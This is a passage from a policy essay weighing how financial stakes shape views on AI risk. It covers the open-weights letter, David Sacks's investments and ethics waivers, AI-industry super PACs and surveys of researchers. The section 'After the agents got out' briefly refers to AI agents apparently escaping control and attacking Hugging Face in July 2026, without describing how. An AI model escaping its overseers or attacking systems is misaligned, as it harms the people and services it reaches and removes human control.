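| Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Developing models, some or all of them open | Depend on the freedom to publish |
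| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, General Catalyst | Shares in start-ups | Lower the start-ups' costs |
| Uber, Spotify, DoorDash | Services that use AI | Offer cheaper models and a choice of supplier |
| Google, OpenAI | Access to closed models, with some open releases | Compete with their best products |
| Linux Foundation, EleutherAI | Nonprofit work on open technology | Serve their mission |

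Most of the organisations that signed the letter would gain from the policy they asked for, so the increase from 25 signatories to 235 adds little evidence that open weights are safe. Many of the later signatories may want cheaper software and have no view on catastrophic risk.

The letter doesn't require Google or OpenAI to release anything, and both abstained at first. This makes their support less persuasive, even though they seem to have signed against their interest. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave Anthropic isolated. The two compete for business customers, and in an April memo about how to win them, OpenAI's chief revenue officer told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear". Amazon's case is stranger because it is Anthropic's largest investor, though it also rents out the computers people use to run open models.

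### Anthropic's answer

Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American firms from using Chinese models would do nothing about his main fears, because a hostile government could still train a model in secret and the ban would be unlikely to cover terrorists.

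He asked for three other things: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control, and even about using targeted laws to deal with distillation. He rejected the assumption that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers, and he expected the reverse in biology.

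Anthropic also has a very large commercial stake. It sells access to closed models at premium prices, investors valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to go public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). All three of Amodei's proposals would help it. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back its cheapest competitors, and compulsory tests would cost it little because it already runs them. Critics also questioned its complaints about copying because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

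On the other hand, Amodei opposed the measure that would have protected Anthropic most directly, and admitted that it would have. That counts in his favour, though he said it after people had accused him of wanting a ban. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, thought Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but warned that restrictions could favour large AI companies and wouldn't stop sophisticated attackers. The firm wanted rules based on capability and risk more than on openness, which is close to Amodei's third proposal.

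Both sides profit from their own answer, so the better policy is the one that depends least on trusting either. Testing before release requires less trust than waiting for demonstrated harm, provided that someone other than Anthropic sets the tests and that open models that pass may be published.

### Hugging Face and Huang's departure

Hugging Face signed the first version of the letter as an independent company. On 3 September Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. The price is about ten days of Nvidia's revenue. In mid-November secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) still listed the purchase as an announced agreement. When the purchase is complete, Nvidia will own the main site where developers publish open weights, so a law against releasing them would damage one of its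 businesses as well as its chip sales.

Huang resigned as head of Nvidia on 12 November after the disclosure of personal conduct that broke the company's code and had nothing to do with AI policy. The board has ruled out his return. He no longer speaks for Nvidia, but he owned more than 3% of it, and unless he sells those shares he has almost as much reason as before to want the AI boom to continue. His future statements about AI risk will be a fair test of his sincerity only if he gives up the shares.

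## David Sacks, an AI investor in the White House

Unlike Jensen Huang, who had to lobby the Trump administration from outside, David Sacks helped make its AI policy as a member of it. Sacks was an early executive at the payments company PayPal, and in 2017 he co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture firm that backs technology start-ups. In December 2024 Trump chose him as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a role the press called AI and crypto czar. Trump's order of 23 January 2025, which CounselStack reproduces, gave Sacks and two colleagues 180 days to write a national AI plan. Sacks sold some of his investments to take the job and kept others, so his case is a partial test of whether a person's view changes when their financial stake in it shrinks.

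### The waivers

Sacks was a special government employee, a part-time official who may work no more than 130 days in twelve months and faces looser ethics rules than a full-time one. He had said he wanted to split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley, which would mean spending about 130 of the year's roughly 260 working days in Washington. In September 2025, Senator Warren's office (2025) asked him whether he had exceeded the limit.

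A part-time official must still obey section 208 of the federal criminal code, which bars officials from working on matters that will directly and predictably affect their own finances. The White House can waive the ban if it judges that an official's financial interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of his work.

Sacks received a waiver for cryptocurrency on 5 March 2025. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic critic of his, quoted it in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. The White House accepted that his work could affect the value of the crypto investments he had kept, but argued that they made up less than 3.8% of his investments. For someone with $1 billion invested, that could be almost $38 million. Someone that rich might not care about the amount, but most people would want to know the sum as well as the percentage.

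The Lever quotes the waiver as applying to "particular matters of general applicability", meaning rules for a whole industry. It would not have covered a decision about a single company, such as a government contract.

The White House published a memo on David Sacks's AI holdings in June 2025. Axios (2025) reported that he was apparently selling his shares in companies that build the main AI models or run the largest data centres.

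| Holding | What Sacks and Craft did with it |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin, Ethereum, Solana and other crypto assets | Sold more than $200 million, at least $85 million of it his own |
| Private shares in crypto companies | Kept some |
| Amazon, Meta and xAI | Sold |
| Groq, which designs AI chips | Sold |
| Anduril (weapons), Replit (AI coding tools) and SpaceX | Craft still held shares in 2026 |

Weiss's *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (2025) reported the crypto sales, and the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) listed Anduril and Replit among Craft's investments. Sacks remained a partner at Craft throughout, so he could still gain from the start-ups after selling his shares in the large companies. SpaceX has since taken over xAI, so Craft now has an interest in a company in which Sacks had sold his stake.

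*Trump's AI, Crypto Czar David Sacks Divests Stake In xAI* (Haider, 2026) reported that Sacks had missed "massive gains" by selling his stakes in xAI and Groq, which had just announced a licensing deal with Nvidia. This is the best evidence against the charge that he took the job to get rich, but it doesn't show that he had no financial interest left in how the government treated AI.

### What The New York Times found

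On 30 November 2025 The New York Times published an investigation of Sacks. According to Gizmodo, the newspaper found that he and Craft still held 708 technology investments, including 449 in companies with ties to AI. The Times also found that his filings classed 438 companies as software or hardware even though they promoted AI. The two groups must overlap, because together they exceed 708.

Neither count shows much about how rich AI could make him. By late 2025 nearly every software company offered something it called AI, and a trivial holding counts the same as a huge one. A filing that labels such companies as software, though, makes his interest in AI look smaller than it is. The value of his stakes would be more informative, but Warren was still asking the ethics office for his total investments in May 2025.

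According to Nusca's *It’s good business to be the U.S. AI and crypto czar* (2025), the Times alleged that Sacks had positioned himself "to profit from Mr. Trump's directives". The newspaper said he had made recommendations that went against national-security advice, and that his media company had co-hosted an AI summit with Trump as the main speaker. It didn't accuse him of anything illegal, as Nonzero's *The David Sacks Problem(s)* noted.

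Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said the reporters moved to a new allegation whenever he disproved one. He hired Clare Locke, a defamation law firm, to write to the Times. According to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict*, the letter said he had sold the relevant holdings on time and denied that he had influenced government purchases or promoted particular companies. His lawyers urged the Times to abandon the article, but the paper stood by it.

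His holdings and policies are on record, and light regulation plainly helps the kind of company that Craft owns. The claim that he chose the policies for this reason is an inference. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics, made a similar inference in an NPR report, Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), when she called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis and aimed to let him profit. Anyone can read the waivers and judge their analysis, but they don't show what the White House intended. Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, which called on him to resign, said his part-time status exempted him from key anti-corruption laws. It exempted him from some rules but not from section 208, which is why he needed a waiver.

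Sacks also overstated his case. In a post that emptywheel (2025) quotes, he complained that the Times would not accept that he had "no conflicts of interest to uncover", though officials without conflicts don't need waivers. He also said on his podcast, *All-In*, that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. The crypto waiver said only that the White House had consulted the office and made the decision itself. Trump had fired the office's director a month before the waiver.

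### Doomers and monopolists

Sacks gave his most substantial argument against the people he calls "doomers" in a post on X in August 2025. He said they had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave its rivals far behind, but the best models had stayed close together. This was fair evidence against that scenario, but it didn't address the worry that people might misuse AI, or that several companies might each lose control of a system.

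In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He wanted companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's fears. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as 404 Media reported. Andreessen had made the same charge with his "bootleggers and Baptists" argument, but Sacks made it as a government official and against a specific company.

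Amodei replied with a statement that stressed how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on and denied that Anthropic's models were politically biased. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. That is a good answer about SB 53, but Sacks's charge is more plausible when applied to the chip controls and action against distillation that Anthropic has also asked for.

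Amodei's friendly tone is weak evidence of what he thought, because the government was a customer and could harm his company. Bloomberg reported that Sacks's criticism had fuelled federal scrutiny of Anthropic, but Sacks denied this, according to Fortune (2025).

In May 2026 Sacks compared Anthropic to Standard Oil on *All-In* and said that talk of safety could distract people from an emerging monopoly, according to the summary by Shortform (2026). He thought another 18 months of exponential growth could give the company unprecedented dominance. Brad Gerstner, another investor, objected that it was too early to talk of monopoly. Market share isn't the same as capability, so Sacks didn't strictly contradict his post of the previous August. But he had taken comfort then that no company was pulling away, and now he thought one might. This made him worry about Anthropic's market power, but apparently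 didn't lead him to reconsider the doomers' scenario.

### One rulebook

Sacks's main legislative aim was preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Michigan Public reported that the White House set the idea aside the first few times Sacks pressed for it, before Trump signed an executive order on 11 December.

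A president can't repeal state laws, so the order directed the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" ones in court. States had passed more than 100 AI laws, mostly to restrict deepfakes or make companies disclose more about their models. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the order, and Craft's start-ups would also benefit, since a company with ten employees would struggle to follow fifty sets of rules. Sacks said the country needed "a single federal or national framework", but the order targeted state laws before Congress had agreed on a replacement.

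He also argued that state laws would "stymie innovation" and let China "race ahead". BusinessWorld's *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025), an opinion column, complained that the White House used China as a bogeyman until technology companies wanted to sell to it. Three days before signing the order, Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down* later noted that Sacks had presided over the loosening of Biden-era limits on chip shipments.

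The two policies are consistent if one believes, like Huang, that China will be less dangerous if it depends on American technology. They fit Sacks's investments less well, because selling advanced chips to China has no obvious benefit for American start-ups, which may have to compete for the same chips. Nvidia gains much more, so Sacks's friendships and philosophy seem to explain his position on chip sales better than his investments do.

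### The ninety-day review

Sacks left the czar's post in March 2026, saying his time as a special government employee had ended. He became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, which also includes Andreessen and Zuckerberg. According to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), he kept his direct access to Trump.

He used it two months later. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials with its ability to find weaknesses in computer systems, and a White House team had spent months on an order under which companies would let the government examine new models before release. The review was voluntary and could last 90 days. A White House official told Politico that all the companies had agreed to it, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*. Sacks phoned Trump at the last minute, and Trump scrapped the order.

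Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, were caught off guard and unhappy, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banks. He and Wiles persuaded Trump to sign a slimmer order on 2 June, with a 30-day review. Sacks called the review period a "game changer" because laboratories could now comply without delaying new models (MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026)). He also told people who feared an "FDA for AI" that the order forbade a new licensing system (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026)).

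His objection to a 90-day review had some merit. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that closed models are four to eight months ahead of open ones, many of the best of which are Chinese, so a three-month delay would use up between three-eighths and three-quarters of that lead. But the review would delay only the release, and the company could keep training its next model in the meantime. Officials also knew about Mythos in February, two months before Anthropic released it in April. If the review had started then, it might have delayed the release by only about a month.

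The dispute is also the best test of whether selling his shares changed his view. The review would have applied to the developers of frontier models, and he had sold his holdings in Meta and xAI. Supporting it would have cost him little directly, but he fought it as hard as he had fought state laws, which is some evidence that he means what he says. The evidence would be stronger if he had sold everything, because Craft's start-ups build their products on new models and benefit when those models are released sooner.

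It is harder to say whether his view came before his stake because, like Andreessen, he has long had money in technology, in his case since PayPal. Trump presumably chose him partly for his outlook, which would be selection. But Sacks does not object to all government intervention. In 2023 he was among the most vocal people calling for a government rescue of Silicon Valley Bank, where many start-ups kept their money. He wrote in late 2025 that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", then warned a few weeks later that a reversal of the investment boom "would risk recession". Rescuing depositors differs from regulating AI models, and many people without start-ups supported the rescue, but his positions on both suited investors like him.

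### After the agents got out

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 frightened several of Trump's aides, who were by then meeting almost daily to discuss possible safeguards. Sacks did not change his position. When Amodei and others called for a coordinated slowdown in September, he asked why they needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). That is a fair question for a company that says it is frightened of its own product, but companies slowing down together would probably need the government to grant them relief from antitrust law.

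At a Politico event that week he said that existing laws on product liability and fraud were largely sufficient for now. "It is the responsibility of these companies to maintain control of their products," he added. He evidently accepts that losing control of an AI system is a real possibility. Existing law would work reasonably well for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the victim can identify the developer and sue. It would fail after a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage. American product liability law is mostly state law, so he was relying on state courts to do some of what he didn't want state legislatures to do.

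He and his co-hosts were less measured on *All-In*. They spent much of an episode portraying the alarm over Jacob Coxon's warnings as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign, according to Basu. Even if somebody had organised it, Coxon's warnings could still be correct. Sacks has also given his blessing to a midterm election effort worth more than $100 million against candidates who want tougher rules. Basu reports that people inside the AI laboratories fear any warning about catastrophic risk will soon count as opposition to Trump.

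Trump sided with Sacks, at least for the time being, but others were pressing him too. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk stalled a separate plan for an industry-funded regulator by speaking to the president personally. Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, kept pushing for more scrutiny of AI models. Some administration officials also privately researched Sacks's businesses to see whether he could profit from blocking regulation. The Journal did not report what they found.

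## The Leading the Future super PAC

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a super PAC that tries to elect members of Congress who would override state AI laws, which only Congress can do permanently. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Nearly all of Leading the Future's money came from Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife.

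### The committees and their donors

The main committee funds other committees to do its advertising. Think Big works on Democratic races and American Mission on Republican ones, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on federal filings. Another committee, Building the Future, began advertising for supporters of data centres in mid-October 2026. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which campaigns on AI policy and doesn't have to name its donors.

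Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.3 million in income for 2025. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, which the filing splits equally between the firm's two founders. Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million, the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026. About two-thirds of these contributions to the main committee therefore came from Andreessen Horowitz and one-third from the Brockmans.

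The group's own totals are much larger. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025, and by April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Bloomberg later described the $140 million as money donors had committed. Pledges and gifts to the nonprofit probably explain most of the difference. One of those pledges, a second $25 million from the Brockmans, never arrived.

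The strategy comes from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which with its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that Fairshake spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and $40 million helping to unseat Sherrod Brown, a senator from Ohio who was sceptical of crypto. Andreessen and Horowitz are among Fairshake's biggest donors, and Josh Vlasto, a strategist for Leading the Future, also works for it. Doug Calidas, who lobbies for tougher AI rules, said that members of both parties feared a repeat. Such a threat can also influence legislators whom the group never attacks, because those who remember Porter's defeat may quietly drop a bill.

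### One national framework

Leading the Future says it wants a single national framework for AI. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the super PAC's mission as opposing policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority", or make AI's benefits harder to deliver. According to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), reporters at the Washington news site NOTUS thought "national framework" was the industry's euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

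The phrase "national framework" could describe a strict law or a nearly empty one, so voters can't learn much from it. Jesse Hunt, the group's spokesman, pointed out after the midterms that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. That threshold makes a federal law easier to block, but blocking one leaves the state laws in force. The donors therefore need Congress to pass a law that overrides the states, and the duties they accept in return will be the best evidence of what they want.

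Meta has put money into state elections instead. The Los Angeles Times reported that the company announced $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another, the American Technology Excellence Project. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an unsigned tracker, counted only $1.9 million in spending from these funds by late June 2026. Spending on state races makes sense for a company that doubts Congress will act soon, or that wants allies in state government whatever Congress does.

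### Advertisements about something else

Leading the Future's advertisements usually don't mention AI. In Texas, American Mission spent nearly $750,000 promoting Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer, as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. In Manhattan, Think Big, funded by the same donors, attacked a Democrat over his links to Trump's immigration crackdown.

In the first section's terms this is strategic speech, since the message is chosen to suit the audience and has little to do with why the donors are paying. But it is fairly open, because the committees file reports and the group says what it wants from Congress. Unlike the other statements by investors and companies that dismiss AI risk, the advertisements contain no claim about whether AI is safe, so there is no such claim to check. The donors evidently judged that voters wouldn't respond well to praise of AI, and they were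 probably right. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

The group has also faced a complaint about disclosure. The Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (May 2026) accused Think Big and American Mission of paying for goods and services through shell companies so that the public couldn't see who received the money. The allegation comes from a campaign group and concerns the committees' suppliers, not their large donors, who are on record.

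### The campaign against Alex Bores

The Democrat in Manhattan was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who sponsored the RAISE Act, one of the first AI safety laws to pass a state legislature. It requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law is similar to California's SB 53, although Bores's original bill was stricter.

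Bores ran for an open seat in Congress, and Leading the Future made him its first target. Think Big's mailings and text messages urged voters to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE", the federal immigration agency. Bores had worked for Palantir, a data company with ICE contracts. He called the claims false and said he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE. He also noted that Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder who supports the immigration crackdown, was a donor to Leading the Future.

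Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), which draws on filings up to 1 December. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) shows that a committee in the Public First network spent $15.03 million supporting him. Reports of $13.2 million rely on older filings. Bores lost the primary on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% and fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher had 39.1%.

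Bores's supporters outspent Think Big by nearly two to one, so Think Big's money alone does not explain his loss. Lasher also had $10 million of help from a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Together, that super PAC and Think Big spent about $18 million on the winning side. The retiring congressman and Governor Kathy Hochul both endorsed Lasher. Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, so voters who followed her advice were hardly voting against it.

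The attack may even have helped Bores, since it let him run as the man the AI industry feared. He said in February that the group's openness about its motive had been "nothing but a benefit so far". Nobody can know whether he would have won without the attack. The campaign was also a mixed warning to other legislators, because it showed that an opponent of the industry could lose but could also attract $15 million.

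### The midterms, counted two ways

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Two of the super PAC's races had not yet been called at the time. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

Federal filings show smaller sums. They list independent expenditures, which are advertising and other campaigning for or against a candidate that a group pays for without coordinating with any candidate. Citation Needed had counted $37.3 million of these for Leading the Future by 22 November. Public First's Democratic arm reported $18.5 million by 1 December and its Republican arm $7.9 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

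| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Total spending | At least $54 million (Bloomberg) | More than $63 million (its own count) |
| Independent expenditures in filings | About $37 million | About $26 million |
| The Bores race | $8.2 million against him | $15.0 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

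The totals and the filings can both be right. Think Big had spent $23.1 million by mid-October but reported only $18.8 million of independent expenditures by December, so at least $4 million went to other things. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, which isn't a federal contest. Some of the rest may have gone through the two nonprofits. Still, the choice of count matters, because Public First spent more by the totals and Leading the Future spent more by the filings.

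The success rates, 85% and 59%, are weaker evidence of influence than they seem, because a group can win nearly every race by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. Spending in a safe seat can still matter when the primary is close, as it was in Manhattan. The Intercept found in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, HR NEWS reported.

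Leading the Future's biggest exception was Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. The network spent $5.2 million on her, by Citation Needed's count, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) treats the election as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's donors. Data centres were unpopular, and several Democrats campaigned against them, including Sherrod Brown, who won back a Senate seat two years after Fairshake helped to remove him. But Democrats won almost everywhere that night, which hurt Public First too. It had spent more than $850,000 on Scott Singer, a Florida Republican who lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed in the primaries.

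The network's winning candidates also didn't always agree with its donors. Byron Donalds became governor-elect of Florida with the network's help, then endorsed state AI rules that the donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats it spent most on, wants federal "guardrails" and says that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids". The spending may still have gotten the donors a hearing from such politicians, which is useful when Congress is drafting a law.

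### Anthropic's side

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Public First wants transparency rules for frontier developers and controls on chip exports, and it opposes preemption of state laws. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. The nonprofit doesn't have to disclose its other donors, so Public First is no more transparent about its funding than Leading the Future.

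According to The Intercept, Anthropic gave its money on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. This does little to separate the company from the campaign, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that Dario Amodei and five of his employees also personally gave the network about $3.2 million.

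Anthropic would gain from some of what Public First wants, such as the chip controls that Amodei has also asked for. But opposing preemption leaves Anthropic, like every other developer, subject to many state laws. The network's successful candidates include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Most of the industry's candidates won, and Public First lost the race it spent most on, so it is hard to accept Carson's description of the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

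### Greg Brockman's second $25 million

Donations are better evidence than speeches of what donors want, because they cost money, but they are poor evidence of how dangerous donors think AI is. Someone who expects a catastrophe might fund Leading the Future because he thinks fifty sets of state rules would slow down careful American companies and help China. Someone who finds the idea of a catastrophe absurd might fund it because complying with rules costs money. Similarly, a donor to Public First might fear a catastrophe, or might only want rules that his company can meet more easily than its rivals can.

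Brockman and his wife supplied a third of the main committee's contributions, even though his company, OpenAI, publishes warnings about its own models. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* identified GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, the highest on the company's scale. Brockman can't call severe risks negligible without contradicting his own company.

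Leading the Future had said that the couple would give a second $25 million in early 2026. The money didn't come, and in June Brockman told OpenAI's staff on Slack that they had "no plans to donate more at this time". *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that the New York Times published the message on 30 September. Brockman wrote that he felt terrible that the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". In May he had said that he didn't agree with all of the super PAC's spending decisions.

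None of these reasons concerns whether AI is dangerous or whether the states should regulate it. OpenAI employees had criticised the first donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and ten days before Brockman's message OpenAI had said that no outside political group spoke for it. He seems to have stopped because giving was losing him more goodwill than before. Bloomberg linked his decision to employees' anger after the Bores race, but the gift was already overdue by the end of March, nearly three months before the primary. His withdrawal did the group little harm, since it still had $34 million in October.

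The employees' reaction is better evidence of belief. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded to oppose groups like Leading the Future. They work for a company that tougher rules would bind, and many presumably own part of it, so they were giving against their financial interest. Brockman gave far more, but giving even a few thousand dollars is a larger sacrifice for most people than giving $25 million is for a billionaire.

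On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). This is compatible with Leading the Future's stated aim, because a mandatory national law could also replace the state laws that the group objects to. But Brockman's money had gone to a group that spent $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress, even though Bores was one of the few candidates in the country who had already written binding safety rules.

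## People with and without a stake, compared

OpenAI's president and some of its employees funded opposing super PACs, though most of them presumably own part of the company, so a financial stake alone can't explain which side they chose. But individual differences should average out across a large enough group. If money makes people dismiss AI risk, a large survey should show that researchers in companies are less worried about it than researchers in universities.

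### What surveys of researchers show

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ* on its methods. In 2023 it heard from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. It asked 1,321 of them for the probability that AI progress would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

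*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the same median, 5%, for researchers in industry and in academia. AI Impacts also asked how good or bad it would be overall if machines came to outperform people at every task. The median industry researcher gave a 12.75% chance to an "extremely good" outcome, the median academic gave 10%, and both gave 5% to an "extremely bad" one. So people in industry seem slightly more hopeful about the benefits but no less worried about an extremely bad outcome.

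This is evidence against a large effect of money, but it is weaker than it looks because people tend to estimate probabilities in round numbers, so quite different groups can share a median. Suppose, with invented figures, that 35% of academics answered below 5%, 20% answered exactly 5%, and 45% answered above it, while in industry the shares were 48%, 20% and 32%. People in industry would be much less worried, but both medians would still be 5%. "Industry" is also a crude category that includes both an engineer who forecasts a supermarket's stock levels and somebody who owns shares in OpenAI.

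Other differences between respondents mattered more than who employed them. Those who had thought a lot about the question gave a median answer of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. The median for researchers who had graduated in Asia was 10%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey, found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may read more about the risks.

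AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received replies from about a tenth of the recipients and analysed 1,580 responses. The median had doubled to 10%. The article gives no separate figures for industry and academia. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents frontier companies, which now publish less in the venues from which it drew its sample. This is a serious gap for this comparison, because the missing people have some of the largest stakes.

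In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that a team at University College London asked researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% of 3,718 answers named existential risk, and the share was about the same in academia and industry. This is compatible with AI Impacts' findings, since somebody who puts extinction at 10% may still worry most about fake news, which is already here. Karanam also noticed that researchers worried more about how people use AI than about how companies build it. Investors like Anjney Midha had wanted the law to make the same distinction, so that preference, at least, isn't limited to people with money in AI.

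Estimates also depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk a more than 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But a loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so an expert could give such an estimate without expecting anyone to die.

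### Professors with company money

Financial and career ties between universities and technology companies make it harder to compare the two as separate groups. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) searched the web pages and CVs of 267 research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for ties to 14 large technology companies. Of the 149 professors whose direct funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from one of the companies at some point. When they also counted doctoral funding and past jobs, including internships, the figure rose to 125 of 148 (84%).

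These percentages leave out professors who had published too little about their funding to be classified. If none of them had ties, the broader figure would be 47%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. Governments ask professors who write about AI ethics for advice, and 32 of the 33 with known histories had some tie. But direct company funding was equally common among AI researchers in general (about 58% in both groups), so the companies don't seem to have singled out the ethicists.

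Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies' funding of professors to the tobacco industry's funding of science, but they don't claim that technology companies meant to influence anyone. Lawsuits uncovered documents that showed the tobacco companies' intentions, and nobody has comparable documents from the technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla also didn't check whether funded professors held different opinions from unfunded ones, and an internship fifteen years ago may have had no lasting effect on a professor's opinions.

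Later counts confirm that the ties are common and that researchers seldom declare them. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) covers nearly 11,000 papers from three conferences. Between 15 and 20% of the purely academic papers acknowledged a company, but only three of all the papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11% of papers at ten conferences acknowledged industry funding in 2020, and 9% in 2022. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), which counts authors instead of grants, reports that more than a third of the 2024 papers about language processing had at least one author with a company affiliation.

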